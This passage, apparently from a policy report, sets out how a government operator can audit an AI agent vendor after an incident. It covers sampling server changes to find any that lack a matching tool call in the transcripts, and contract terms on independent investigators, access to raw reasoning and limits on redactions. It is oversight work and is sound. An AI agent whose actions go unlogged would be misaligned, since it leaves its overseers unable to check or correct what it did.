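Some events will have no match, and the final account should list them, along with the periods and machines that have no records. Borrowing a test from Wijk and colleagues, the operator can pick 100 changes on its servers at random and look for the tool call behind each one. If seven have none, the operator knows roughly how incomplete the transcript is and can search the gateway's log for those seven.

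Outside investigators can help when the operator and the vendor disagree, but a company has a strong incentive during an incident to bargain over what they may see. The contract should name the investigators, or specify who will choose them, before the work begins. It should let them follow the evidence beyond the dates the vendor proposes, draw their own sample of transcripts, return after their first findings, and use an analysis model that the vendor does not control.

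The contract should also limit redactions to stated grounds, such as unfixed flaws or personal data, and give the operator the unredacted version. Vendors may resist, especially over raw reasoning. But OpenAI let outsiders read its models' raw reasoning on its premises, and Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's risk analysis, so a government offering a large contract has grounds to ask for both terms.
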